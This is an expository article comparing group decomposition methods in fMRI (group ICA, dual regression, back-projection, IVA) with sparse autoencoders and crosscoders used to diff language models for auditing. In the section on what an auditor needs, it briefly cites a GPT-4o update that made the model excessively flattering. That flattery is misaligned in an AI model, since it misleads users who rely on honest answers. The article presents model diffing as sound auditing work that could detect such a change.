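# Group decomposition in brain imaging and shared feature dictionaries for language models

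## The common problem: matching components across brains and across models

Group decomposition is a family of statistical methods in brain imaging for finding patterns of activity that many people share, and then recovering each person's own version of those patterns. The data usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records a blood-oxygen signal over time at many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have begun to develop similar methods. They train one dictionary of "features" on the internal activity of several language models, or of several layers or training stages of one model, partly so that an auditor can see what changed between one model and the next.

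Both fields have the same problem. A method that splits one brain's activity into components doesn't label them, so a researcher who runs it on each of two people can't tell from the output which components correspond, or whether a given component has a counterpart at all. The solution depends mostly on what the individuals had in common before the analysis began.

### Two data matrices

In a resting scan, the subject lies still with no task. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* (Lundervold, 2010) gives a typical length of four to six minutes, with one image every one to three seconds, or 80 to 360 images in total. If we write each image as a row of numbers, one per voxel, and stack the rows, we get a matrix $X_k$ for subject $k$ with $T$ rows (time points) and $V$ columns (voxels). In practice, $V$ is much larger than $T$. *ICA of fMRI Group Study Data* (Svensén, Kruggel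 and Benali, 2002) analysed scans of five people viewing an alternating checkerboard. The first subject's matrix had 228 rows and 4,703 columns, although it covered only three slices of the brain.

A component pairs a spatial map (a weight for each voxel) with a time course (the strength of that map at each moment). Decomposing the scan means writing it as a sum of such pairs:

$$X_k \approx A_k S_k$$

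The columns of $A_k$ are the time courses and the rows of $S_k$ are the maps.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At any given layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, its activations. Stacking these vectors for model $m$ gives a matrix $H_m$ with one row per token and one column per activation dimension, and interpretability researchers factor it in the same way, $H_m \approx F_m D_m$ (leaving out a constant offset). Each row of $F_m$ is the code for one token, the list of how strongly every feature is active there. Each row of $D_m$ is a decoder direction, the vector that a feature adds to the activations when it is active. Put side by side, the two vocabularies line up fairly well:

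| Brain imaging | Language models |
|---|---|
| Subject | Model (or layer, or training checkpoint) |
| Voxel | Activation dimension |
| Time point | Token |
| Map | Decoder direction |
| Time course | A feature's strengths across the codes |

### Independent components and sparse features

A matrix can be factored in infinitely many ways that fit the data equally well, because $(A M)(M^{-1} S) = A S$ for any invertible matrix $M$. Choosing one factorisation therefore requires a criterion beyond fit.

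Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals by assuming that their sources are statistically independent. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, $x = As$, and the listener knows neither the weights $A$ nor the voices $s$. Assuming that the voices are independent is nearly enough to recover both $A$ and $s$. The method works when the sources are independent, their distributions are not Gaussian, and $A$ is square and invertible (Hyvärinen, 2013, *Independent component analysis*).

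Plotting two sources against each other shows why the condition about Gaussians is needed. If the sources are independent and uniformly distributed, the points fill a square. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point along the columns of $A$, so the data still contain information about the mixing. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance instead form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data is enough to recover the original axes.

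Even when all the conditions hold, the scale, sign and order of the components remain arbitrary. Doubling a source and halving its column of $A$ leaves the data unchanged, as does multiplying both by −1. The order is arbitrary because the components are summed. These ambiguities don't matter within a single analysis.

In fMRI, researchers could assume independence between the time courses or between the maps. Most choose the maps because, as Svensén and colleagues explain, there are far fewer images than voxels. An algorithm can therefore always find as many independent time courses as there are samples, and these will normally give no information about real common sources.

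A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on sparsity instead. The motivation is an idea called superposition, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The SAE therefore has a dictionary much larger than the activation vector but may use only a few entries at a time. In a common version, which Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, take as their building block, the reconstruction of an activation vector $x$ is

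$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{lat}})\big)+b$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, TopK keeps the $k$ largest, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), hundreds of features are usually active out of ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Unlike in ICA, sign and scale are not arbitrary, because strengths cannot be negative and Ognev and colleagues rescale the decoder directions at every training step so that a feature's magnitude is entirely in the code. The order of the features is still arbitrary, as it is in ICA.

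Independence and sparsity may be more closely related than they sound. A component that is near zero most of the time and occasionally large is both sparse and strongly non-Gaussian. Brain-imaging researchers have argued over which of the two properties their algorithms pick out. Daubechies and colleagues claimed that the two most popular ICA algorithms for fMRI select for sparsity. Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that their experiments did not show this.

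Components come in arbitrary order, so component 7 in one person need not resemble component 7 in another, and comparing two analyses requires matching their components. A simple baseline in *Modeling Shared Responses in Neuroimaging Studies through MultiView ICA* (Richard, Gresele and colleagues, 2020) is to run ICA on each subject separately, then align the results with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for finding the best one-to-one pairing between two lists.

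That works as long as a one-to-one pairing exists, but often it does not. Calhoun, Liu and Adalı (2008), in *A review of group ICA for fMRI data*, point out that because the data are noisy, ICA may not unmix two subjects in the same way. Svensén and colleagues found a group component that seemed to summarise two components ICA had found in one subject's data alone, and one-to-one pairing cannot match one component to two. Results can also differ because most ICA algorithms start from a random point and can settle on a poor solution, as Hyvärinen notes.

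The problem appears to be worse for SAEs. Ognev and colleagues cite earlier findings that separately trained SAEs learn mostly different features even when only the random seed differs. So an auditor who trains one SAE on the old model and another on the new one, then looks for features without a partner, will find many, most of which may not reflect any difference between the models. This is the main argument for decomposing the data from all brains or models jointly.

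### Which axis lines up

A joint decomposition stacks the individual matrices into one and factors the combined matrix. This only makes sense if one axis means the same thing in every individual matrix, and which axis that is depends on the experiment.

Resting subjects have no timing in common. Their thoughts wander independently, and the fiftieth image of one person bears no relation to the fiftieth image of another. What they can have in common is space. Researchers warp every brain onto a standard template, a step called registration, after which a given voxel refers to roughly the same place in each head. The columns now correspond, so the matrices go on top of one another:

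$$\begin{pmatrix} X_1 \\ \vdots \\ X_K \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} A_1 \\ \vdots \\ A_K \end{pmatrix} S$$

Temporal concatenation gives all subjects the same maps $S$ and each subject their own time courses. The most widely used forms of group ICA take this approach. According to Calhoun and colleagues, it seems to work better for fMRI than the alternative, most likely because the signal varies much more between people in time than in space.

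For people watching the same film, the clock is common property. Twelve minutes in, every brain is responding to the same scene. The rows correspond, and the matrices can go side by side:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X_1 & \cdots & X_K \end{pmatrix} \approx A \begin{pmatrix} S_1 & \cdots & S_K \end{pmatrix}$$

Now the time courses $A$ are common and the maps are individual. Svensén and colleagues used this layout for their checkerboard subjects, who all saw the stimulus on the same schedule. They did not need registration, because the calculation does not use voxel locations, and the five subjects could have different numbers of voxels, from 4,479 to 6,306. Richard and colleagues later built a more careful model on the same principle and applied it to several datasets, including one of sixteen people watching an episode of *Sherlock*.

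Two language models reading the same text look a lot like two people watching the same film. Row 5,000 of each matrix holds the response to the same word. The columns, on the other hand, do not correspond: dimension 300 in one model has nothing to do with dimension 300 in an unrelated model, which may not even have the same number of dimensions. The natural layout is therefore side by side,

$$\begin{pmatrix} H_1 & H_2 \end{pmatrix} \approx F \begin{pmatrix} D_1 & D_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

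which is in essence the crosscoder that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced: an SAE with one code for several layers or models and a separate decoder for each. Lindsey and colleagues define sameness accordingly. A crosscoder feature counts as the same in two places if it is active on the same data points, whatever direction it takes there. They contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all layers of a model, so that a feature counted as the same only if it kept the same direction.

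If this reading is right, the brain imaging methods closest to the crosscoder are the shared-time-course methods for film watching, and standard group ICA is a more distant relative. Richard and colleagues' model is especially close because their fMRI experiments also assume that the time courses are independent, just as a crosscoder encourages sparsity in the codes. Svensén and colleagues also use common time courses but assume that the maps are independent. The methods differ, too, in what remains to be estimated afterwards. Group ICA on resting data produces a time course for each subject but not each subject's own map, whereas a crosscoder produces a decoder direction for each model but not each model's own code.

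Different models split text into different tokens, so even their rows don't line up automatically. Ognev and colleagues extend a window of text in each model until all the windows contain the same string, then read the activations at the last token of each. Some pairs of models also have matching columns, such as a fine-tuned model and its base, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the two decoder directions of a shared feature were highly aligned in almost all cases, though for a few thousand features the correlation was very low or even negative. Such pairs could probably be matched along either axis.

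A method can also construct common columns. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) first uses small adapters to translate four models into one coordinate system, then applies a single SAE in that space, with one encoder and one decoder for all four. This is effectively registration to a template, and like group ICA on resting data, it gives common directions and individual codes. On matched inputs, the sets of active features in two models overlapped by about 60 percent (intersection divided by union). A crosscoder that assigns one joint code to both models could not have shown the other 40 percent, because it produces only one set of active features for both.

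### What an auditor needs

Lindsey and colleagues compare the auditor's task to reviewing software, where an engineer reads the changes since the last version rather than the whole program. Interpretability researchers call this approach model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, stress its use for finding "unknown unknowns", tendencies that nobody thought to test for. Their example is a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering, a change that model diffing could hypothetically have flagged before release. They also hold that, for safety work, missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm. That seems right up to a point, but an auditor with thousands of false alarms to check may well miss the real feature. Ognev and colleagues add that the dictionary should work when only one model is running, and that its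 features and their descriptions should stay the same when a new model is added.

Whether a shared decomposition can deliver this comes down to three questions, and they apply equally to brains and to models.

Temporal concatenation gives everyone the same maps, so if one person's visual area lies a centimetre from the usual place, the discrepancy has to appear elsewhere in the results, where it may mislead. In much of brain imaging, such differences are a nuisance because the goal is a group result, but the purpose of an audit is to find them.

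Another issue is identifiability, meaning whether ideal, unlimited data would determine the components up to harmless changes in order, sign and scale. If the components are not identifiable, a feature that looks new in the second model may only be another equally good way to describe what was already in the first.

Back-reconstruction is the step from the group result to the individual. In fMRI, a common method is dual regression, which fits the group maps to one subject's data to get that subject's time courses, then fits those time courses to the same data to get the subject's maps. The equivalent step for a crosscoder can use joint encoding, which selects the active features from all models' activations together, or solo encoding, which selects them from one model's activations alone.

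The comparison between the fields has limits, and some of the differences make the auditor's work easier. Svensén and colleagues had 228 images per subject in the checkerboard experiment, while Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs of activations. fMRI signals also include noise from heartbeat, breathing and head movement, whereas a model given the same text twice produces the same activations, up to rounding. Techniques that brain-imaging researchers developed for scarce and noisy data may therefore be of little use for language models, and noise is rarely a good explanation for errors in a shared dictionary.

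Researchers can also test a language model's feature by changing its strength and observing the effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. When they steered with a feature they had labelled as alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the model's censorship of sensitive topics changed as expected from the label. A brain-imaging researcher who doubts a component can collect more scans or compare it with anatomy, but cannot use a scanner to change the component's strength.

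Crosscoders use much larger dictionaries than group ICA. Group ICA extracts no more components than there are time points and usually far fewer; in their second experiment, Svensén and colleagues reduced 864 dimensions to 200 before running it. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder has 131,072 features for activation vectors a few thousand numbers long, and the one that Lindsey and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has a million. The standard uniqueness result for ICA requires as many sources as measurements, which makes the mixing matrix square. It therefore does not apply to these larger dictionaries, which have to rely on sparsity instead to constrain the solution.

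Finally, a model comparison often has only two "subjects". The film datasets that Richard and colleagues use have between 11 and 19 subjects, which is small for brain imaging but enough to give some idea of how much people ordinarily differ. A researcher can check whether an unusual scan falls outside that ordinary variation, but an auditor with only a base model and one fine-tuned version would have to train more models to estimate how much models ordinarily differ.

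## Group ICA and the recovery of individual brain maps

Temporal concatenation gives every subject the same maps. To study how patients differ from healthy people, or how networks change with age, researchers need a map for each person, which they have to recover from the group result and the individual scans. The two common methods are back-projection, which reverses the steps that led to the group maps, and dual regression, which fits the finished maps to each scan. The developers of the two methods disagree about which is safer for comparing groups of people. Both methods share a weakness, which is that the map they recover for an individual depends on the group maps they start from, and this probably matters more for the comparison with language models.

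### From many scans to one set of maps

Calhoun and colleagues introduced group ICA in 2001, and their toolbox, GIFT, still follows the same basic sequence. In *Preserving subject variability in group fMRI analysis*, Michael, Anderson and colleagues (2014) describe it in five steps, four to find the group maps and one to recover each individual's maps.

The sequence begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Applied to subject $k$'s scan $X_k$, with $T$ images and $V$ voxels, it gives $p$ orthogonal patterns over time, which form the columns of a $T \times p$ matrix $P_k$. The reduced data are

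$$Y_k = P_k^\top X_k$$

This matrix still has a column for every voxel but only $p$ rows, and each row is now a weighted combination of images. (Many analyses also whiten the rows, which means rescaling them to equal variance. The formulas here leave that out.)

Next, the reduced matrices of all $K$ subjects go on top of one another, which makes a stack $Y$ with $Kp$ rows. PCA then reduces the stack to $C$ rows, where $C$ is the number of components the researcher wants. If $Q$ is the matrix for this reduction and $Q_k$ is the block of it that belongs to subject $k$, the result is a sum with one term per subject:

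$$Z = Q^\top Y = \sum_k Q_k^\top P_k^\top X_k$$

Wylie, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Principal Components for Data-Driven Multiresolution fMRI Analyses*, write the group matrix in this form, with rows and columns swapped. Finally, ICA factors it as

$$Z = B S$$

where $S$ holds the group maps and $B$ is a $C \times C$ mixing matrix. Standard ICA needs a square mixing matrix, and the group reduction provides one.

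PCA removes some noise, but much of the reason for compressing the data so heavily is to save computer memory. Rachakonda, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Efficient PCA Methods for Large Group ICA*, consider 100 subjects, each scanned for 20 minutes at one image per second, with about 70,000 voxels inside the brain. Running a standard PCA on all the data at once would take roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and more than 16 hours on a server. Ways of saving memory can distort the result, however. On large datasets, early versions of GIFT put subjects into random groups of four, reduced each group separately and whitened the output. Rachakonda and colleagues point out that the whitening gave all of a group's components the same variance, so the final PCA no longer reflected how strong each one had been.

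*A baseline for the multivariate comparison of resting-state networks* covers resting scans of 603 people, with 152 images each. The researchers kept 100 principal components per subject and 75 for the whole group. Four raters inspected the 75 resulting maps and classified 28 as brain networks. The rest were artefacts, such as the effects of head movement, or unclear cases.

Group ICA is based on the model $X_k \approx A_k S$, in which a network covers the same voxels, with the same relative weights, in every person. The time courses $A_k$ can differ, so two people can use a network at different moments and with different strength, and two networks can rise and fall together in one person but not in another. Michael and colleagues note that group ICA can still capture some spatial variation between subjects, within limits. This is possible because the final step allows the maps to differ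 between subjects.

### Back-projection

Each PCA reduction can be approximately undone. Multiplying $BS$ by $Q_k$ gives an approximation of subject $k$'s reduced data, and multiplying that by $P_k$ gives an approximation of the original scan:

$$X_k \approx P_k Q_k B S$$

Comparing this with $X_k \approx A_k S$ suggests an estimate of the subject's time courses, $A_k = P_k Q_k B$. The original back-projection method, now called GICA1, uses these time courses and then looks for the maps that best fit the subject's reduced data. If a superscript plus stands for the pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution when an ordinary inverse does not exist, the maps are

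$$S_k^{\text{GICA1}} = (Q_k B)^{+} Y_k = A_k^{+} X_k$$

GICA3 starts from the sum instead. Because $S = B^{-1}Z$ and $Z$ has one term per subject, the group maps also have one term per subject, and GICA3 takes that term as the subject's own maps:

$$S_k^{\text{GICA3}} = B^{-1} Q_k^\top P_k^\top X_k$$

Erhardt, Rachakonda and colleagues (2010) introduced GICA3 in *Comparison of multi-subject ICA methods for analysis of fMRI data* and listed two advantages. The subjects' maps add up to the group map, and multiplying a subject's time courses by that subject's maps reproduces the scan, except for what PCA discarded. They also tested an intermediate version, GICA2, but they report results for GICA1 and GICA3.

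With a little algebra the two formulas become easier to compare. The columns of $Q$ are orthonormal, so $B^\top B$ equals the sum of $A_j^\top A_j$ over all subjects $j$, and therefore

$$S_k^{\text{GICA1}} = \big(A_k^\top A_k\big)^{-1} A_k^\top X_k \qquad\quad S_k^{\text{GICA3}} = \Big(\sum_j A_j^\top A_j\Big)^{-1} A_k^\top X_k$$

GICA1 and GICA3 both start from $A_k^\top X_k$, which measures how closely each voxel's signal follows each time course. When two time courses are correlated, a voxel that follows one will also seem to follow the other, so both methods multiply on the left by an inverse matrix to correct for this. GICA1 computes the correction from the subject's own time courses. GICA3 computes it from all subjects' time courses pooled together, which makes it more stable but less suited to a subject who differs from the group.

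### Dual regression

Dual regression needs only the group maps and the subject's original scan:

$$\hat{A}_k = X_k S^{+} \qquad\qquad \hat{S}_k = \hat{A}_k^{+} X_k$$

The regression on the left fits each image as a weighted sum of the group maps. The weights across images are the subject's time courses. The regression on the right then fits each voxel's signal as a weighted sum of those time courses, and these weights across voxels are the subject's maps.

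Dual regression doesn't use $P_k$ or $Q_k$, so it also works with maps from other sources. In *Using Dual Regression to Investigate Network Shape and Amplitude in Functional Connectivity*, Nickerson, Smith and colleagues (2017) mention atlases and group ICA on a separate set of people as options, but they generally recommend maps from the dataset under study because these include components for that dataset's artefacts and noise. *Parallel multilink group joint ICA*, which introduced pmg-jICA, adapts the procedure, using the same two regressions to recover a separate version of some joint maps for each brain network instead of for each person.

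These formulas can give misleading weights when signal strength differs between people. Suppose a network consists of two voxels and its group map is (1, 1). In a typical person both voxels carry the same signal $a$, with unit variance, and dual regression returns the map (1, 1). In another person the first voxel is 50 percent stronger, so the signals are $1.5a$ and $a$. The estimated time course is their average, $1.25a$. The second regression then gives weights of 1.2 and 0.8, so it looks as if the unchanged voxel had become weaker. Dividing the time course by its standard deviation before the second regression gives the correct map, (1.5, 1).

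Nickerson and colleagues showed the same effect in simulated scans of 36 people, which they built from the maps of eight real networks and time courses from real scans. In half of the people, they raised activity by 50 percent in one region of the default mode network, which is more active when people are at rest than when they perform a task. Without the division, dual regression gave differences between the two halves throughout the network, some in the wrong direction, whereas with the division only the altered region differed. Nickerson and colleagues therefore consider the division necessary. Its drawback is that the resulting maps combine the shape of a network with its strength, and dual regression alone cannot separate the two.

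Head movement can look like a difference in strength too. Nickerson and colleagues also compared 20 people who had moved less than a millimetre in the scanner with 19 who had moved more, after matching the groups for psychiatric diagnosis. Dual regression showed widespread differences between the two groups in a network associated with executive control. Differences between patients with schizophrenia and healthy people appeared in overlapping areas, but disappeared when the researchers excluded everyone who had moved more than 1.5 mm. The smaller sample may partly explain this, although lowering the statistical threshold did not bring the differences back.

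### What the subject-level reduction removes

Back-projection and dual regression look quite different on paper, but GICA1 is very nearly a form of dual regression. The columns of $Q$ are eigenvectors of $YY^\top$, from which it follows that $Q_k = Y_k Z^{+}$. Substituting this into the formula for GICA1's time courses gives

$$A_k = P_k Q_k B = P_k P_k^\top X_k S^{+} = P_k P_k^\top \hat{A}_k$$

GICA1's time courses are thus the dual regression time courses filtered by $P_k P_k^\top$, which removes everything outside the $p$ patterns that PCA kept for that subject. Both methods then compute the maps in the same way. If PCA keeps all the patterns, the filter changes nothing and the two methods give identical results, as Erhardt and colleagues also report.

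If PCA discards a lot, the filter can bias the comparison between people. PCA ranks patterns by how much of the variance they explain in one person's scan, so it may discard a network that is weak in that person. Suppose someone's two networks match the group maps exactly and have uncorrelated time courses, but the second has only a fifth of the amplitude of the first. If PCA keeps one pattern, it keeps the first network's time course. GICA1 then returns nothing for the second network, while dual regression on the full scan returns the right shape at a fifth of the strength. In a study of patients whose second network is weakened, GICA1 would make that network look absent. It could also miss a real difference in a network that is weak in everybody.

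Real analyses keep more than one pattern. The 603-person study kept 100 principal components from 152 images, and the researchers explain that they chose a relatively large number because it stabilises back-reconstruction. Wylie and colleagues kept 295 from 300 in their simulations, which must make the filter almost harmless. Analyses with strong compression need more care.

Dual regression avoids the filter, but the reduction can still affect its results because the group maps come from the reduced data. If PCA has discarded a network in nearly every subject, that network will hardly show up in the group maps, and dual regression will have no group map from which to recover it.

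### The dispute over group comparisons

Each side in the dispute recommends the method it helped to develop. Calhoun and Adalı, who were among the founders of group ICA, co-wrote Erhardt and colleagues' comparison, which favours GICA3. Beckmann and Smith helped to develop dual regression at Oxford and co-wrote Nickerson and colleagues' paper, which favours that method.

Erhardt and colleagues object that dual regression is inconsistent, because it estimates time courses by assuming that everyone has the same maps, then uses those time courses to estimate maps that differ. They argue that this lets parts of one component appear in another's map, since time courses are often somewhat correlated. They simulated 32 subjects with eight components and varied the number of principal components per subject from 60 down to 4. GICA3 consistently gave good maps, while GICA1 and dual regression consistently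 gave good time courses. In one simulated subject, the dual regression map for the task-related component contained traces of a different component, while the GICA3 map was clean. The methods differed in similar ways on real scans of 28 people listening for an occasional unusual sound, although the true maps for those scans are unknown.

Nickerson and colleagues reply that back-projection is a heuristic whose results can depend strongly on the subject-level reduction. They consider dual regression to be based on a proper statistical model, which makes it "theoretically well-principled and practically 'safer'" for comparing groups. They accept that back-projection can do well in simulations, but suspect that it needs the right settings to do so.

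The two sides agree on more than this suggests. When GIFT's developers added dual regression as an option, they wrote in the *New Features* release notes that the overall results were "quite similar" to those of back-projection, though they recommended GICA3 for the most accurate maps. Nickerson and colleagues also accept that the two approaches are generally equivalent if the subject-level PCA does not reduce the data. The filter formula explains why this holds for GICA1, since GICA1 without the reduction is dual regression. This also undercuts the charge that back-projection is merely heuristic. Erhardt and colleagues' objection about contradictory assumptions seems fair, but it must then apply to GICA1 as well.

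GICA3 is harder to judge because it uses a different correction even when PCA discards nothing. Nickerson and colleagues can't resolve this with their simulations, because they ran only dual regression and, as they acknowledge, did not let a network's location vary from person to person, which causes problems for both methods.

### A four-voxel example

Imagine a brain with four voxels and two networks. The group maps are (1, 1, 0, 0) for network 1 and (0, 0, 1, 1) for network 2. In one subject, network 2 sits one voxel to the left, so the subject's true maps are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The true time courses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are uncorrelated and have unit variance, and there is no noise. The signals in the four voxels are then

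$$x_1 = a_1 \qquad x_2 = a_1 + a_2 \qquad x_3 = a_2 \qquad x_4 = 0$$

Since the group maps don't overlap, the regression for the time courses just averages the two voxels in each map:

$$\hat{a}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) = a_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_2 \qquad\qquad \hat{a}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_3 + x_4) = \tfrac{1}{2}a_2$$

Voxel 2 belongs to both of this subject's networks, but the group maps assign it to network 1 alone. Half of network 2's signal therefore ends up in network 1's time course. The estimated time courses have variances of 1.25 and 0.25 and a covariance of 0.25, so their correlation is

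$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 0.25}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45$$

although the true correlation is zero.

For the maps, dual regression expresses each voxel in terms of the estimated time courses. Since $a_2 = 2\hat{a}_2$ and $a_1 = \hat{a}_1 - \hat{a}_2$, the signals are

$$x_1 = \hat{a}_1 - \hat{a}_2 \qquad x_2 = \hat{a}_1 + \hat{a}_2 \qquad x_3 = 2\hat{a}_2 \qquad x_4 = 0$$

The weights on $\hat{a}_1$ give the correct map for network 1, (1, 1, 0, 0). The weights on $\hat{a}_2$ give (−1, 1, 2, 0) for network 2, where the true map is (0, 1, 1, 0). Dual regression correctly removes voxel 4 from the group map of network 2 and adds voxel 2. But it gives voxel 3 twice the weight of voxel 2, when the two should be equal, and it gives a negative weight to voxel 1, which is not part of network 2. Dividing the time courses by their standard deviations rescales the map to (−0.5, 0.5, 1,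 0), which has the same errors.

The quality of the fit gives no warning, because the estimated time courses and maps reproduce the scan perfectly. This is the ambiguity of matrix factorisation again. If the subject's true factors are $A_k$ and $S_k$ and the group maps are $S$, then without noise dual regression returns

$$\hat{A}_k = A_k M \qquad \hat{S}_k = M^{-1} S_k \qquad \text{with } M = S_k S^{+}$$

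provided that $M$ has an inverse. In the example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \tfrac{1}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

and the ½ in the lower left corner is the leak from network 2 into network 1. Dual regression recovers the true components, up to scale, only if $M$ is diagonal. Otherwise the individual estimate depends on the group template as well as on the individual. If the template had been (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), the same scan would have given the correct maps and a correlation of zero. The same person could therefore seem to have differently connected networks in two studies, simply because the other participants were different.

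ICA on this subject's scan alone could in principle have found the true maps. *Modelling with independent components* (Beckmann, 2012) explains that spatially independent maps can overlap, as long as knowing where one lies gives no information about where the other lies. The subject's true maps are independent in this sense within the four voxels, since network 2 covers half of the voxels inside network 1 and half of those outside it. Dual regression uses independence only indirectly, through the group maps, and both of its own steps are ordinary least squares.

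GICA1 gives the same result as dual regression here, because the scan contains only two patterns and PCA can keep both. GICA3 makes a different mistake. Suppose the subject belongs to a large group in which everyone else matches the group maps and has uncorrelated time courses of unit variance. The pooled correction is then almost neutral, and GICA3's maps are proportional to the covariance between each estimated time course and each voxel. Up to scale, the results are:

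| | Map of network 1 | Map of network 2 | Correlation of time courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Dual regression and GICA1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 2, 0) | 0.45 |
| GICA3 | (2, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | −0.45 |

GICA3 recovers the map of network 2 correctly, but its map of network 1 wrongly extends into voxel 3. The time courses that reproduce the scan with these maps are proportional to $a_1$ and $2a_2 - a_1$, which are negatively correlated. A researcher using dual regression would therefore conclude that this person's networks tend to be active together, while one using GICA3 would conclude that they tend to alternate.

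Running dual regression again with the subject's new maps as the template changes nothing in the example, because the new maps are mixtures of the true ones and regressing the scan on them returns the same time courses as before. Choosing one mixture over another requires a further criterion. Nickerson and colleagues suggest that an iterated version of dual regression may be necessary when networks vary in location, and the version they cite, by Kim and colleagues, adds a preference for sparse maps. That would help here, since (0, 1, 1, 0) has fewer non-zero weights than (−1, 1, 2, 0). Independent vector analysis (IVA) and group-information-guided ICA (GIG-ICA) instead apply the independence criterion to each subject's own maps.

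A crosscoder could make the same kind of error with the roles reversed, since its models share a code rather than a set of maps. Suppose some of another feature's activity in one model leaks into a feature's strength in the joint code. That model's decoder directions can compensate, as the negative weight did in voxel 1, and the reconstruction will still be good. An auditor comparing the decoder directions would see a difference between the models and might mistake it for a change in what the feature does. Crosscoders have some protection against this, because training favours sparse codes and a leak makes a feature active on more tokens than necessary. The two regressions in dual regression do not favour sparsity.

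## Simulated brains with known differences: group ICA against independent vector analysis

The dispute over back-reconstruction is hard to settle with real scans because nobody knows the true maps. In a simulation, researchers choose the maps, so they can measure how closely each method recovers them. The usual tool is SimTB, a toolbox from the group that develops GIFT. It draws each network as one or more blobs on a single slice of an artificial brain, multiplies the maps by time courses and adds noise. The user can shift, rotate or resize any network in any simulated subject.

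Allen, Erhardt and colleagues (2012), in *Capturing inter-subject variability with group independent component analysis of fMRI data*, used SimTB to test how much subjects can differ before group ICA fails. Group ICA captured spatial differences well as long as the subjects' activations overlapped moderately. They also found that splitting, where one network is spread over several components, depended on how much subjects varied in space and time and on the amount and quality of the data. Two years later, Michael and colleagues simulated larger differences between subjects and compared group ICA with independent vector analysis.

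### Independent vector analysis

Independent vector analysis (IVA) finds every subject's maps at the same time and never computes a group map. PCA first reduces each subject's scan to $C$ rows, $Y_k$. IVA then estimates a separate unmixing matrix $W_k$ for each subject, which gives that subject's maps:

$$S_k = W_k Y_k$$

Regressing the original scan on these maps gives the time courses, so there is nothing to back-reconstruct.

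Separate ICAs would also give every subject a $W_k$, but with the components in arbitrary order. IVA prevents this by linking the subjects. It makes the components within a subject as independent of one another as possible, and makes each component as dependent as possible on its counterparts in the other subjects. If $s_{nk}$ is the map of component $n$ in subject $k$, IVA minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{C}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(s_{nk}) - I(s_{n1},\dots,s_{nK})\Big) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log|\det W_k|$$

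Here $H$ is entropy, which for a given variance is highest when the values are Gaussian, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the $K$ maps of component $n$ depend on one another. The logarithms stop the algorithm from lowering the entropies by shrinking the maps. Arvila, Nordhausen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independent vector analysis* that without $I$ the cost is the sum of $K$ separate ICA costs. The $I$ term lowers the cost when related maps have the same number $n$, so minimizing the cost puts everyone's components in the same order.

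IVA compares subjects' maps voxel by voxel, so it still needs registration, but it only assumes that the maps are statistically related. An equivalent for language models might give each model its own code and train matched features to be active on the same tokens. A crosscoder makes the stronger assumption that the codes are identical.

The links between subjects also help identify the components. ICA cannot separate two Gaussian sources in a single dataset, but it may be possible to separate them with two subjects. Suppose the subjects' maps correlate at 0.9 for component 1 and at 0.3 for component 2. Mixing the two components would make component 1 in one subject correlate with component 2 in the other, violating the model's assumption that different components are uncorrelated, so the true components can be identified. If both correlations are 0.6, however, rotating both subjects' maps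 by the same angle leaves these correlations unchanged, and the components remain ambiguous. Anderson, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Vector Analysis*, derived the general conditions for identifiability, including those under which the components have the same order in every dataset.

The example suggests that IVA may have trouble when subjects are too similar. If every component correlates at almost 1 between subjects, the correlations no longer help to tell components apart. *Constrained Independent Vector Analysis with Reference for Multi-Subject fMRI Analysis* (Vu, Laport and colleagues, 2023) lists very low variability between subjects as one of the conditions in which IVA performs worse.

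### Moving the networks

Michael and colleagues first simulated five subjects, six networks and 150 images per subject. They used dual regression to recover the individual maps from group ICA. They also tried other back-reconstruction methods on the most variable data, but group ICA still had larger errors than IVA. The table gives their main results for the small simulations. The error for a map or time course is one minus its correlation with the true map or time course.

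| Difference between subjects | Group ICA | IVA |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the networks only | Maps correlate above 0.999 with the truth | Above 0.991 |
| One network shifted, resized or rotated | Mean errors below 0.005 | Below 0.005 |
| Two networks, both moved a long way | Mean map errors of 0.1 to 0.2 | Below 0.02 |
| One network shifted, and nine components requested instead of six | Mean error of 0.4 for the shifted map | 0.001 |

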